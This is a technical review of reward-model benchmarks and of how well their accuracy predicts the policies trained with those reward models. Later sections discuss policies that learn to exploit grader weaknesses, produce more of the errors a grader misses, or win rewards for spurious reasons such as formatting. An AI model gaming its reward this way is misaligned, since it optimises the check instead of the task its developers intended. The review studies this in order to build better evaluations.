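Paraphrasing is more informative because real answers vary in wording. It lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points for these three models, more than typos did. Part of this drop may be a correction rather than a sign of fragility, because a Llama model paraphrased both answers in each pair, which would have blurred the stylistic differences between a strong author and a weak one. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, since Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand.

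The most accurate of the seven ordinary reward models (those that output a score) lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. An original benchmark score can also be too low, since QRM-Llama3.1-8B rose from 70% to 91% when every line of both programs had the comment "bad".

### Sampled answers instead of edited ones

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning behind Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark that uses Chatbot Arena votes. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences guides the policy's training.) They criticise earlier benchmarks for forcing mistakes by editing a good answer or changing the prompt, "introducing bias on how errors look and occur". During training, a reward model scores the policy's ordinary answers, so they wanted test cases with "unforced"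 errors.

The benchmark takes its prompts from five tests whose answers a program can check, in subjects such as mathematics, science and coding. Four language models answered the prompts, and each prompt comes with 32 answers from one model, for a total of 81,760 answers to 2,555 prompts. Because the same model wrote both the right and wrong answers to each prompt, a reward model can't identify the right ones by recognizing which model wrote them.

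Frick and colleagues usually dropped prompts on which a model was right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. This removes trivial questions and lucky guesses, but it also removes questions that a model nearly always gets wrong. Graders with similar weaknesses may find those errors the hardest to spot, so the benchmark could overstate how reliable those graders are.

Automatic labels can also be wrong, because a program that checks only the final answer will accept a solution that reaches it by faulty reasoning. Such solutions were common among the hardest problems in ProcessBench.

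When reward models had to choose between one right and one wrong answer, the best average accuracy over the five tests was 69%. The accuracy of language model judges also depended heavily on their instructions. Claude 3.5 was right on 86% of the mathematics pairs with one judging prompt and 63% with another.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also uses sampled answers, but to open-ended requests that no program can check. Its prompts come mainly from WildChat, and 14 models of varying ability answered them. GPT-4 Turbo then listed five features that a good answer to each prompt should have, and scored the answers by those features. Each of the more than 18,000 pairs consists of two answers to the same prompt that received different scores.

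This method removes the bias from edited errors but introduces one from the labels. People agreed with the labels on 75.4% of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the labels on 83.8% of all the helpfulness pairs. Above the human agreement rate, a higher score may mean only that a grader judges more like GPT-4, or it could mean that the grader is more consistent than individual people, who often disagree about preferences.

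OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest overall score in RMB, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large both beat it on helpfulness. GPT-4's labels may have favoured GPT-4o because the two models are closely related, but any such advantage was not decisive.

RMB also has a best-of-N test, in which a grader must rank one good answer above every bad answer in a list. GPT-4o's helpfulness score fell from 81.5% on pairs to 63.9% on lists. As on RewardMATH, much of the fall comes from having more bad answers to beat. If every list had two bad answers and GPT-4o's mistakes were independent, it would pass 0.815² = 66.4% of the lists. Lists still resemble best-of-N sampling more closely than pairs do.

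### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, with new prompts and more bad answers. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts, covering four of the domains, are previously unreleased requests from WildChat users. The team checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common language model tests, to reduce the chance that reward models or their base models had already seen them.

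Outside the Ties domain, each case has one good answer and three bad ones. The last column of the table shows the average over the 21 models in the paper's main results.

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the bad answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | Replies to altered prompts | 92.7 |
| Safety | 450 | Natural failures and jailbroken models | 92.4 |
| Ties | 102 | The team, with help from AI models | 79.8 |
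| Factuality | 475 | Natural and instructed errors | 76.7 |
| Math | 183 | Natural errors | 71.7 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Natural errors | 47.0 |

For Focus, a language model rewrote each user's request slightly, and the replies to the rewritten versions became the bad answers. For example, one user asked about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The bad answers instead discuss its environmental effects, its influence on international relations, and American public opinion. The team checked that this method worked but did not check every case.

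The safety prompts come from CoCoNot, an existing dataset about when models should decline a request. Recent models rarely failed on these prompts, so the team added weaker models and used system prompts to jailbreak others. People checked every case. The team left out topics where developers disagree about what a model should do.

Questions in Ties, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have many correct answers. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one. To get full marks, it must also keep the gap between correct and wrong answers larger than the spread among the correct ones. The second requirement matters because a strong preference for "red" over "green" would train a policy to give less varied answers for no good reason.

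For Factuality, models answered some requests normally and others with instructions to make subtle mistakes. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of cases in which the two models disagreed. This should have removed many wrong labels, but it probably also removed many difficult cases.

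For Math, the team drew five answers from each of several strong models and took the most common result as correct. They then checked every case by hand, because most of the models can make the same mistake and programs often misread the final answer.

Precise Instruction Following adds a condition to a user's request, such as "Answer without the letter u". A program checks whether each answer meets the condition. All four answers to a prompt come from the same model, so that a weak answer that meets the condition is not compared with a much better one that breaks it.

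### Are the domains with artificial errors easier?

The two domains with only natural errors have the lowest average scores, and Focus, where all the bad answers are replies to altered prompts, has the highest. We would expect this if artificial errors were easier to detect, but the domains also test different things. Language models process text in tokens rather than letters, so checking a long answer for the letter u is much harder for them than noticing that an answer addresses the wrong question.

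Some graders show a different pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model used as a judge, scored highest on Math (89.8%) and only 80.5% on Focus. The ranking of domains by difficulty therefore depends partly on the grader's strengths.

Malik and colleagues also made a fairer comparison within a single domain, using versions of Factuality with only natural errors, only instructed errors, or both. Reward models scored lowest on the version with only natural errors. The team concluded that reward models are good at detecting instructed errors, but still used both kinds because natural errors alone would have given them too few cases. The final mixture has 213 cases with natural errors and 269 with instructed errors.

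The comparison within Factuality is good evidence of which version is harder, because the kind of task stays the same. Wrong labels could explain some of the difference, though. An answer from a model told to make mistakes probably does contain one, but the label on a natural answer depends entirely on the two language models' verdicts. If they marked some correct natural answers as inaccurate, the natural version would look harder than it is.

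### What the lower scores mean

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Much of this drop could come from RewardBench 2 comparing each good answer with three bad ones instead of one. If a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly and its mistakes are independent, it will rank a good answer above all three bad ones 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, a fall of about 17 points even if the pairs are no harder. The real effect is probably smaller, because a good answer that loses to one bad answer will often lose to the others too.

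The lower score from guessing matters too. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's 73.1% on RewardBench 2 is about 64% of the way from guessing to perfection, while its 70.1% on RM-Bench is only 40% of the way. (The first figure ignores the different scoring in Ties.)

The final score on RewardBench 2 is an unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each prompt in Precise Instruction Following counts about three times as much as one in Focus. Under this scoring, Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) ranks above QRM-Gemma-2-27B (76.7%). If every prompt counted equally, QRM would rank higher, with 83.0% to Gemini's 80.4%.

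The choice of models that write the answers can also favour some reward models. Malik and colleagues had eight models answer 977 prompts and found that reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. To reduce this advantage, they used answers from 20 models across the benchmark.

### Metric capture

Metric capture occurs when developers tune or select models on a benchmark until scores on it rise faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. Malik and colleagues tested for this by comparing scores on the two versions of RewardBench. They trained 120 reward models without using the original benchmark as a target, and also tested models from other developers. The two scores agreed less closely for the outside models than for their own. They took this as a sign that some developers may have tuned their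 models to the first version.

Another possible explanation is that the outside models were mostly strong, and a correlation is usually weaker in a group whose members are all of similar quality. The team's own models varied much more because some were trained on deliberately reversed preferences. Across 17 of the team's models, the correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.97. Leaving out the three weakest, which scored between 6% and 41% on RewardBench 2, lowers it to about 0.90. The paper's text gives no coefficient for the outside models, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference this explains.

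A better test of metric capture would be to make new cases by the original method and see whether scores fall. Preference Proxy Evaluations allows this for human votes, because Frick and colleagues can collect a new set from Chatbot Arena at any time. The reWordBench results are also consistent with metric capture, but rewriting a case can expose weaknesses unrelated to tuning.

RewardBench 2 could develop the same problem as its predecessor. *Beyond Rubrics* (June 2026) uses 100 RewardBench 2 cases from each of five domains to develop written guidance for language model judges, then tests the judges on the remaining 1,263. Both sets come from the same benchmark, so a gain might not carry over to another one.

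### Do the benchmarks still separate good models?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest possible score. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, the benchmark is stagnated. Noise or artifacts in the test, for example, might be holding the top models back, and later models could still improve.

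*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes an index for measuring this:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = gap between the top models' scores / standard error of the gap

An index of at least 0.9 counts as very high saturation, and one below 0.01 as very low. In the RewardBench 2 results, the first and fifth models are 4.6 points apart, and the ordinary standard error of that gap is about 1.5 points. R is therefore about 3, and the index is about 0.0001. The published index has an extra adjustable setting, so it could give a different value, but a gap of three standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance.

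*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that open benchmarks are becoming less useful. It presents eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models selected together. One version reportedly scores 96% on RM-Bench; less than a year earlier, the best model scored 70.1%. If so, RM-Bench has little room left to separate the best reward models. The higher score could reflect real progress, training data that happens to resemble the test, or both.

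The best model in the series scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, compared with 73.1% for its predecessor of the same size. Its score rose by 23.8 points on Precise Instruction Following and 14.8 on Math, but by only 3.4 on Safety and 2.2 on Focus, where the older model was already above 93%. Strong models now differ little on Focus, where seven of the 21 models in the main results scored between 96.2% and 98.4%, a range of about 11 prompts.

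So the answer to the disputed question of whether open benchmarks still discriminate between reward models depends on the part of the benchmark. In these results, RewardBench 2 had the most room for improvement in its two domains with only natural errors. But the results date from 2025 and include models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro that are well behind current ones, so there is probably less room now. These two domains are also the smallest apart from Ties. With 160 prompts, a score of 66% on Precise Instruction Following has a margin of error of about ±7 points, which is too wide to separate reward models of similar quality.

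## How well benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers who choose a reward model by its benchmark ranking usually want a good policy, so the ranking helps them only if more accurate reward models produce better policies. Researchers have tested this by applying several reward models to the same starting policy and comparing the results with the reward models' benchmark scores. The correlations range from 0.87 to below zero. Much of this variation comes from study design, especially which reward models the researchers compared and how the policy used the rewards.

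### Policy regret and the normalised drop ratio

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use the term policy regret for the loss that results from optimising a policy for an imperfect reward model:

regret = (J_best − J) / (J_best − J_worst)

J is the average true reward of the policy's answers. J_best and J_worst are the highest and lowest averages any policy could reach within a given distance of the starting policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities two models assign to the same answers. Regret is 0 for the best policy within that distance and 1 for the worst.

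Nobody can calculate J_best for a language model, so Wen and colleagues estimate the loss with a simpler measure:

normalised drop ratio = (J_trained − J_start) / (J_ideal − J_start)

J_ideal comes from a policy trained the same way, but with the true reward in place of the reward model. Suppose the average true reward starts at 2.0 and would rise to 5.0 with the true reward, but rises only to 4.1 with the reward model. The ratio is 2.1 / 3.0 = 0.7, so the policy made 70% of the possible gain. A higher ratio is better, despite the name, and a negative one means the policy got worse.

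In one simple case, accuracy determines the ratio exactly. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true reward plus random noise, that both are normally distributed, and that ρ is the correlation between the scores and the true rewards of the policy's answers to a prompt. Best-of-N sampling with this reward model achieves a share ρ of the gain that the true reward would bring, whatever N is. The reward model's accuracy on random pairs of the same answers is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. Together these give

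normalised drop ratio = sin[π × (accuracy − ½)]

A reward model with 60% accuracy achieves 31% of the possible gain, one with 75% achieves 71%, and one with 90% achieves 95%. The accuracy used in the formula must be measured on the policy's own answers. If a reward model is right on 90% of templated pairs but only 60% of pairs the policy wrote, using the templated accuracy would give 95% of the possible gain when the real share is 31%.

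### Selecting answers and training on scores

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The reward model only has to rank the best of N answers first, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) points out that any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the selection the same.

Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores. Training changes the policy at every step, so the reward model is soon scoring answers unlike the ones the policy wrote at first. Best-of-N stays much closer to the starting policy, with a KL divergence from it of about ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 6.2 for 1,280.

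Two early studies nevertheless found similarities between the methods. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people judged the answers from both to be of similar quality when they had the same average reward, although reinforcement learning had changed the policy more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also found a similar relationship for both methods between a reward model's score and the score of a second reward model that stood in for the truth. But both studies looked at optimising a policy for a given reward model. A developer choosing between reward models also needs to know whether the same one is best for both methods, and often the best one for one method is not the best for the other.

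### Ten reward models with different amounts of noise

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. They used the same 2,733 RewardBench prompts to measure accuracy and to test the policies. For best-of-N, they sampled 1,280 answers per prompt, and for reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm.

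Accuracy had a Pearson correlation with the normalised drop ratio of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, so it accounted for about 56% and 41% of the variation. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies, and the most accurate reward model often did not produce the best policy. Its mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if it always came first and 0.5 if it always came second, was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO.

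This setting was favourable for predicting the trained policy from accuracy. The test prompts matched the prompts used to judge the policies. Flipping labels at random also makes reward models differ mainly in how noisy they are, whereas reward models from different developers also differ in which mistakes they make. Even in this setting, some results differed from what Wen and colleagues expected from random noise alone.

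Using more answers per prompt improved the predictions slightly. With five answers instead of two, accuracy's Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. When Wen and colleagues simulated a fixed labelling budget, extra answers made little difference with PPO. They helped with best-of-N, but the benefit soon shrank.

The quality of the answers in a pair mattered more than which model wrote them. Accuracy on pairs of a middling answer and a poor one was the best predictor of best-of-N results. For PPO, pairs of a top answer and a middling one were better predictors, presumably because PPO pushes the policy towards answers with high rewards. A test built from sound answers and obvious errors may therefore miss the distinctions that matter late in training.

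Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point also seemed to make PPO more predictable. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 with no penalty to 0.67 with a moderate one. But the main experiment, which used the same reward models and no penalty, gave 0.61, so part of the rise may be noise.

### Human votes on nine trained policies

In an LMArena experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each selected answers from this pool. The team trained one policy on each reward model's choices with direct preference optimization (DPO). They measured the outcome with 12,190 blind votes, in which visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies and three unaltered Llama models.

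The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. On the usual Elo scale, that lead corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, though none of these differences was statistically clear. One of the four, trained with the popular reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 1173 (95% confidence interval 1163 to 1182), which overlaps the starting model's interval of 1168 to 1187.

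On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked 20 chatbots almost exactly as voters did, with a correlation of 0.95, but it agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes. DPO depends on choices between individual answers, so the low agreement was the better warning about the trained policy. Across the nine reward models, accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor of the Arena score, while the correlation between chatbot rankings barely predicted it.

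LMArena also compared ways of combining accuracy across six categories of prompt, such as coding and mathematics. A reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The team suggests that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. This is plausible, but they did not check whether the policies had done so.

A rough comparison from the published tables gives a correlation with the Arena scores of 0.71 for accuracy on hard prompts with human votes, and 0.60 for average accuracy on answers that a program can check. With nine reward models, this difference means little. The human votes also had an advantage, because the Arena scores were based on votes from the same website.

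### RewardBench 2 and the lineage effect

Malik and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model without preference training, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and used 113 reward models to choose among the answers. The reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the average test results of the answers they chose. Liu and colleagues similarly found that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores produced larger best-of-N gains in mathematics and code.

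The 0.87 figure applies to a fairly weak answering model. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models but dropped them because most of the 16 answers these models gave were already right, which left few wrong answers for the reward models to filter out. Current policies are stronger still, so the choice of reward model may matter less on tests as easy as these.

Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train the same Tulu model with 17 different reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 across nine tests.

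| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same lineage, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Same lineage, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The nine well-matched reward models differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark, with no visible difference in the policies they produced. The three highest-scoring reward models overall produced some of the worst policies. All three were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu but had different later training, so even a fairly closely related model counts as a different lineage here.

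Malik and colleagues trained a Llama-based reward model and two Tulu-based ones on the same preferences, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, so the comparison largely isolates the effect of lineage. The Llama-based model scored about 10 points higher on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with it scored 56.4, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 for the other two. The gap between lineages remained when they changed the KL penalty.

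The Llama-based reward models judged Tulu's answers well. In the best-of-N experiment, where Tulu also wrote the answers, they produced the best results of all 17. The problem must therefore come from something that best-of-N does not test, such as the size of the gaps between scores or the answers that appear later in training. Malik and colleagues do not establish which. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

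The benchmark's apparent value for PPO depends heavily on which reward models are in the sample. The scores that Malik and colleagues published give these correlations with RewardBench 2:

| Reward models included | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without the three trained on reversed preferences | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine well-matched ones | 0.71 | −0.26 |

Leaving out three very poor reward models, which no developer would have considered, changes the correlation between benchmark accuracy and the performance of the PPO-trained policy from strongly positive to strongly negative. The benchmark could identify very poor reward models but not the best of the plausible ones.

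### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain how an accurate reward model can be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. If it gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to write, the policy has little reason to change. They measure this with the reward variance:

reward variance = average of (score − mean score)² over the policy's answers to a prompt

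For example, suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C to a prompt, each a third of the time, and A is the best and C the worst.

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for A | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Score for B | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Score for C | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.00027 | 0.127 |

In the simplest kind of policy that Razin and colleagues analyse, the first push towards an answer equals its probability times the difference between its score and the mean score. For A, this is ⅓ × 0.02 = 0.007 with the first reward model and ⅓ × 0.50 = 0.167 with the second, 25 times as large. The second model ranks B and C in the wrong order, but this does little harm at first because training makes both less likely.

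Multiplying the first reward model's scores by 25 would solve the problem here, and developers often put scores on a common scale. Rescaling helps less if a reward model uses most of its range on answers that the policy never writes. For instance, a reward model could give very low scores to crude injected errors and nearly equal scores to all the policy's own answers. It would do well on a templated test, but the policy would still learn slowly from it.

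Razin and colleagues prove that, however accurate the reward model is, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that the best reward model can differ from one policy to another, because the variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write. For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

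A test of the theory used six reward models to train a small language model, Pythia 2.8B. Scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, were treated as the correct ones. Five of the six reward models were trained on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from an outside dataset. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores compressed into a narrower range, so it was still perfectly accurate but had the lowest variance.

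After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. Much of this contrast came from the squeezed reward model. The other five ranked in the same order on variance as on accuracy with Pythia's answers, so we can't tell from them which of the two mattered. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

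High reward variance mainly makes training faster and does not guarantee a good result. In the first few passes, training on some of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM did, but the gains levelled off sooner. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance was also inaccurate. Training on it produced the largest increase in its own scores but not the best policies.

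Which reward model scored higher depended on whose answers were in the accuracy test. The model trained only on Pythia's answers was right on 66.0% of pairs from Pythia and 63.0% of pairs from the outside dataset. The one trained only on outside answers scored 58.7% and 76.2%, respectively. A developer who tested both on the outside dataset would have chosen the reward model that was worse for training the policy.

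Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent advantage in testing on the policy's own answers. The two results are compatible, because their reward models had all learned from the same answers and differed only in how those answers were labelled. Testing on the policy's answers probably matters most when the reward models being compared have trained on different kinds of answers, as models from different developers usually have.

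### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing the better of two answers. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied whether those reasons provide information that accuracy does not. RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, and Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same Qwen3 8B policy, the reward rose steadily in both cases. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

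Lai and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro compare each reward model's reasons with a reference explanation. In one illustration, a user has frozen during a presentation. The better reply is the more sympathetic one, but the reward model picks it because it has bullet points. The verdict is right, but a policy that learned from such verdicts could end up writing more bullet points instead of better replies. The team calls this spurious correctness and combines it with accuracy:

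fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons)

On HelpSteer3, a benchmark of human preferences, RRM-32B had an accuracy of 74.7%, but it gave the wrong reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, so its fidelity score was 30.6%. Qwen3-14B had a fidelity score of 44.5%.

The correlations between these scores and the quality of the trained policies appear to be based on seven reward models. The columns headed "six" exclude RRM-32B and use the policies' published scores.

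| Benchmark | Accuracy, seven | Accuracy, six | Fidelity, seven | Fidelity, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Accuracy therefore predicts poorly largely because of one reward model. With that model excluded, fidelity still predicts better than accuracy, but by a much smaller margin. RRM-32B provides evidence for checking reasons beyond the correlations, because its policy failed badly and its fidelity score, unlike its accuracy, indicated the risk.

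The fidelity score depends on the judgment of Gemini, which wrote the reference explanations and compared the models' reasons with them. Gemini also had the highest fidelity scores on two of the three benchmarks. People mostly agreed with its comparisons in a check of 53 cases. Two of the seven reward models were trained specifically to match such explanations, and they produced the best policies of their sizes. This supports the training method but makes the correlation less general. In one small exception to the correlation, training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its HelpSteer3 fidelity from 44.5% to 40.1%, while its policy's average rose from 59.1 to 59.4.

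### Why the results differ

Small numbers of reward models explain part of the disagreement. A standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval of a correlation r from n reward models is

tanh[artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)]

| Predictor and use | Reward models | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, best-of-N | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, weakest categories, DPO | 9 | 0.80 | 0.29 to 0.96 |
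| HelpSteer3 accuracy, PPO | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3 fidelity, PPO | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Personalized RewardBench, PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The intervals are approximate because the reward models are not a random sample and the last correlation compares ranks. They also overstate the performance of any predictor, such as the weakest categories, that researchers selected because it did best.

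The last row comes from *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a good answer that followed a user's known preferences and a bad one that deliberately ignored them. Reward models' scores on these pairs had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two other benchmarks based on human preferences had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. With six reward models, none of these figures can be distinguished from zero, although the paper describes its benchmark as a faithful predictor. The least accurate of the six models produced the second-best policy with both methods.

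The argument that the ranking is robust relies on the roughly 1,000 test pairs in each domain. That many pairs give a precise estimate of each reward model's accuracy, but they do not increase the number of reward models in the correlation.

The range of reward model quality also matters, as RewardBench 2's PPO results showed. Researchers who include very poor reward models test whether a benchmark can detect failures. A developer choosing among good ones needs to know whether the benchmark can tell them apart, and for PPO, the results from the nine well-matched reward models give no sign that it can.

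Using the same prompts to test accuracy and policies can also raise the correlation between the two. Wen and colleagues did this, and the correlation for PPO weakened steadily when they paraphrased the prompts in the accuracy test. Ma and colleagues' benchmark uses the same prompts and descriptions of users' preferences as their test of the policies. Malik and colleagues removed overlaps with common tests, which makes their best-of-N result more convincing.

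The remaining difference is the optimisation method. Among the same 14 reasonable reward models, those with higher RewardBench 2 scores tended to have better best-of-N results but worse PPO results. LMArena's DPO experiment falls between these two methods because it changed the policy's weights, but its reward models judged only answers from the starting model. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing a reward model to select answers, but for reinforcement learning it is mainly useful for ruling out bad reward models before a trial run.

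### Templated and natural cases as predictors

These studies test how well benchmark accuracy in general predicts the trained policy. None compares how well templated and natural cases predict the same policies, so they do not show that a more realistic test would predict better.

Wen and colleagues compared RewardBench's original answers, some of which contain artificial errors, with answers sampled from four ordinary models. Accuracy on the original answers predicted best-of-N results slightly better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.64 to 0.70 for the sampled answers. For PPO, the original answers' correlation of 0.61 was within the range for the sampled answers. Accuracy on RewardBench's code pairs, most of which differ by only one or two tokens, was also the best predictor of best-of-N results on code prompts, with a correlation of 0.72.

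These results suggest that small artificial edits can be informative, but the experiment could not reveal the harm artifacts do. The true reward always came from one of the ten reward models, and all ten were trained on largely the same data. If they shared a preference for boxed answers, that preference would have counted as correct.

In Malik and colleagues' best-of-N results, Factuality, which mixes natural and instructed errors, was the best predictor among the six domains. Focus, whose bad answers are all replies to altered prompts, was among the weaker ones. The researchers attribute this to Focus testing skills that none of the seven outcome tests measured, which could explain the difference even if artificial errors played no part. They did not report how well the natural and instructed versions of Factuality each predicted the results.

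A direct test would score a few dozen plausible reward models on matched natural and injected errors, then train the same policy with each. The main obstacle is probably cost, because each reward model requires its own training run.

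## Why training magnifies some grader errors and not others

Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how a grader will perform in reinforcement learning, partly because training changes what the grader has to judge. Leaving aside any penalties, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) writes the training objective as maximizing the probability that the grader accepts an output, averaged over prompts. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check decides the reward.) If the grader accepts some kind of error, the policy may produce more of it. The use weights in the first section's gap identity then shift during training, often towards the errors that the grader is worst at catching.

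A test set made before training cannot reflect this shift. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which searches graders for exploitable errors before training, warns that a missed error rate of zero on its generated cases does not mean the rate is zero for all possible outputs.

Training magnifies a grader's error only if the policy can learn what causes it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a grader's errors random if they depend only on whether the output is right or wrong, and systematic if they also depend on some property of the prompt or the output, such as its format. Random errors occur at the same rates whatever the policy writes, but the rates of systematic errors can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them.

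### Random errors

Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 when it accepts an output and 0 when it rejects one. Let ρ+ be its missed error rate and ρ− its false alarm rate. Then

average reward for a good output = 1 − ρ−

average reward for a bad output = ρ+

J = difference between the two = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. This cancels any reward that good and bad answers earn alike, so the training signal depends on the share of good answers the grader accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. This difference is called Youden's index, or J. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that rejects 10% of good answers and accepts 20% of bad answers has a J of 0.7, so the signal in favour of good answers is 70% as strong as with a perfect grader.

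*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. This makes the gap between the average signals for good and bad answers J/σ. In their model, the share of bad answers shrinks towards zero if J is positive, stays constant if J is zero, and grows towards one if J is negative. As long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

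The delay can be long, though. If the grader never rejects a good answer, the share of bad answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, so reducing it tenfold takes about 3.2 times as much training. With any false alarms, the share falls in proportion to 1/t, and the same reduction takes ten times as much. Developers stop training at some point, so a policy that learns more slowly usually ends up worse. When Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write Python, it scored 20.8 with a clean grader. According to Gupta and Joshi, it scored 16.0 at a J of 0.3 when most of the grader's mistakes were false alarms, and 14.6 when most were missed errors.

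Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, added much more noise. They reversed the rewards for every answer to a random 40% of mathematics questions, which gives an overall J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. When they reversed the rewards for half of the questions, which gives a J of zero, training failed.

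Other models are less tolerant. Gupta and Joshi point out that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weak reasoning, since it did poorly even with correct rewards.

Qwen's result probably overstates how well models can learn from noisy rewards. Lv and colleagues also rewarded the same model for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking any answers, and its score reached 70.2% before declining. Most of the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had, which even a poor reward can bring out.

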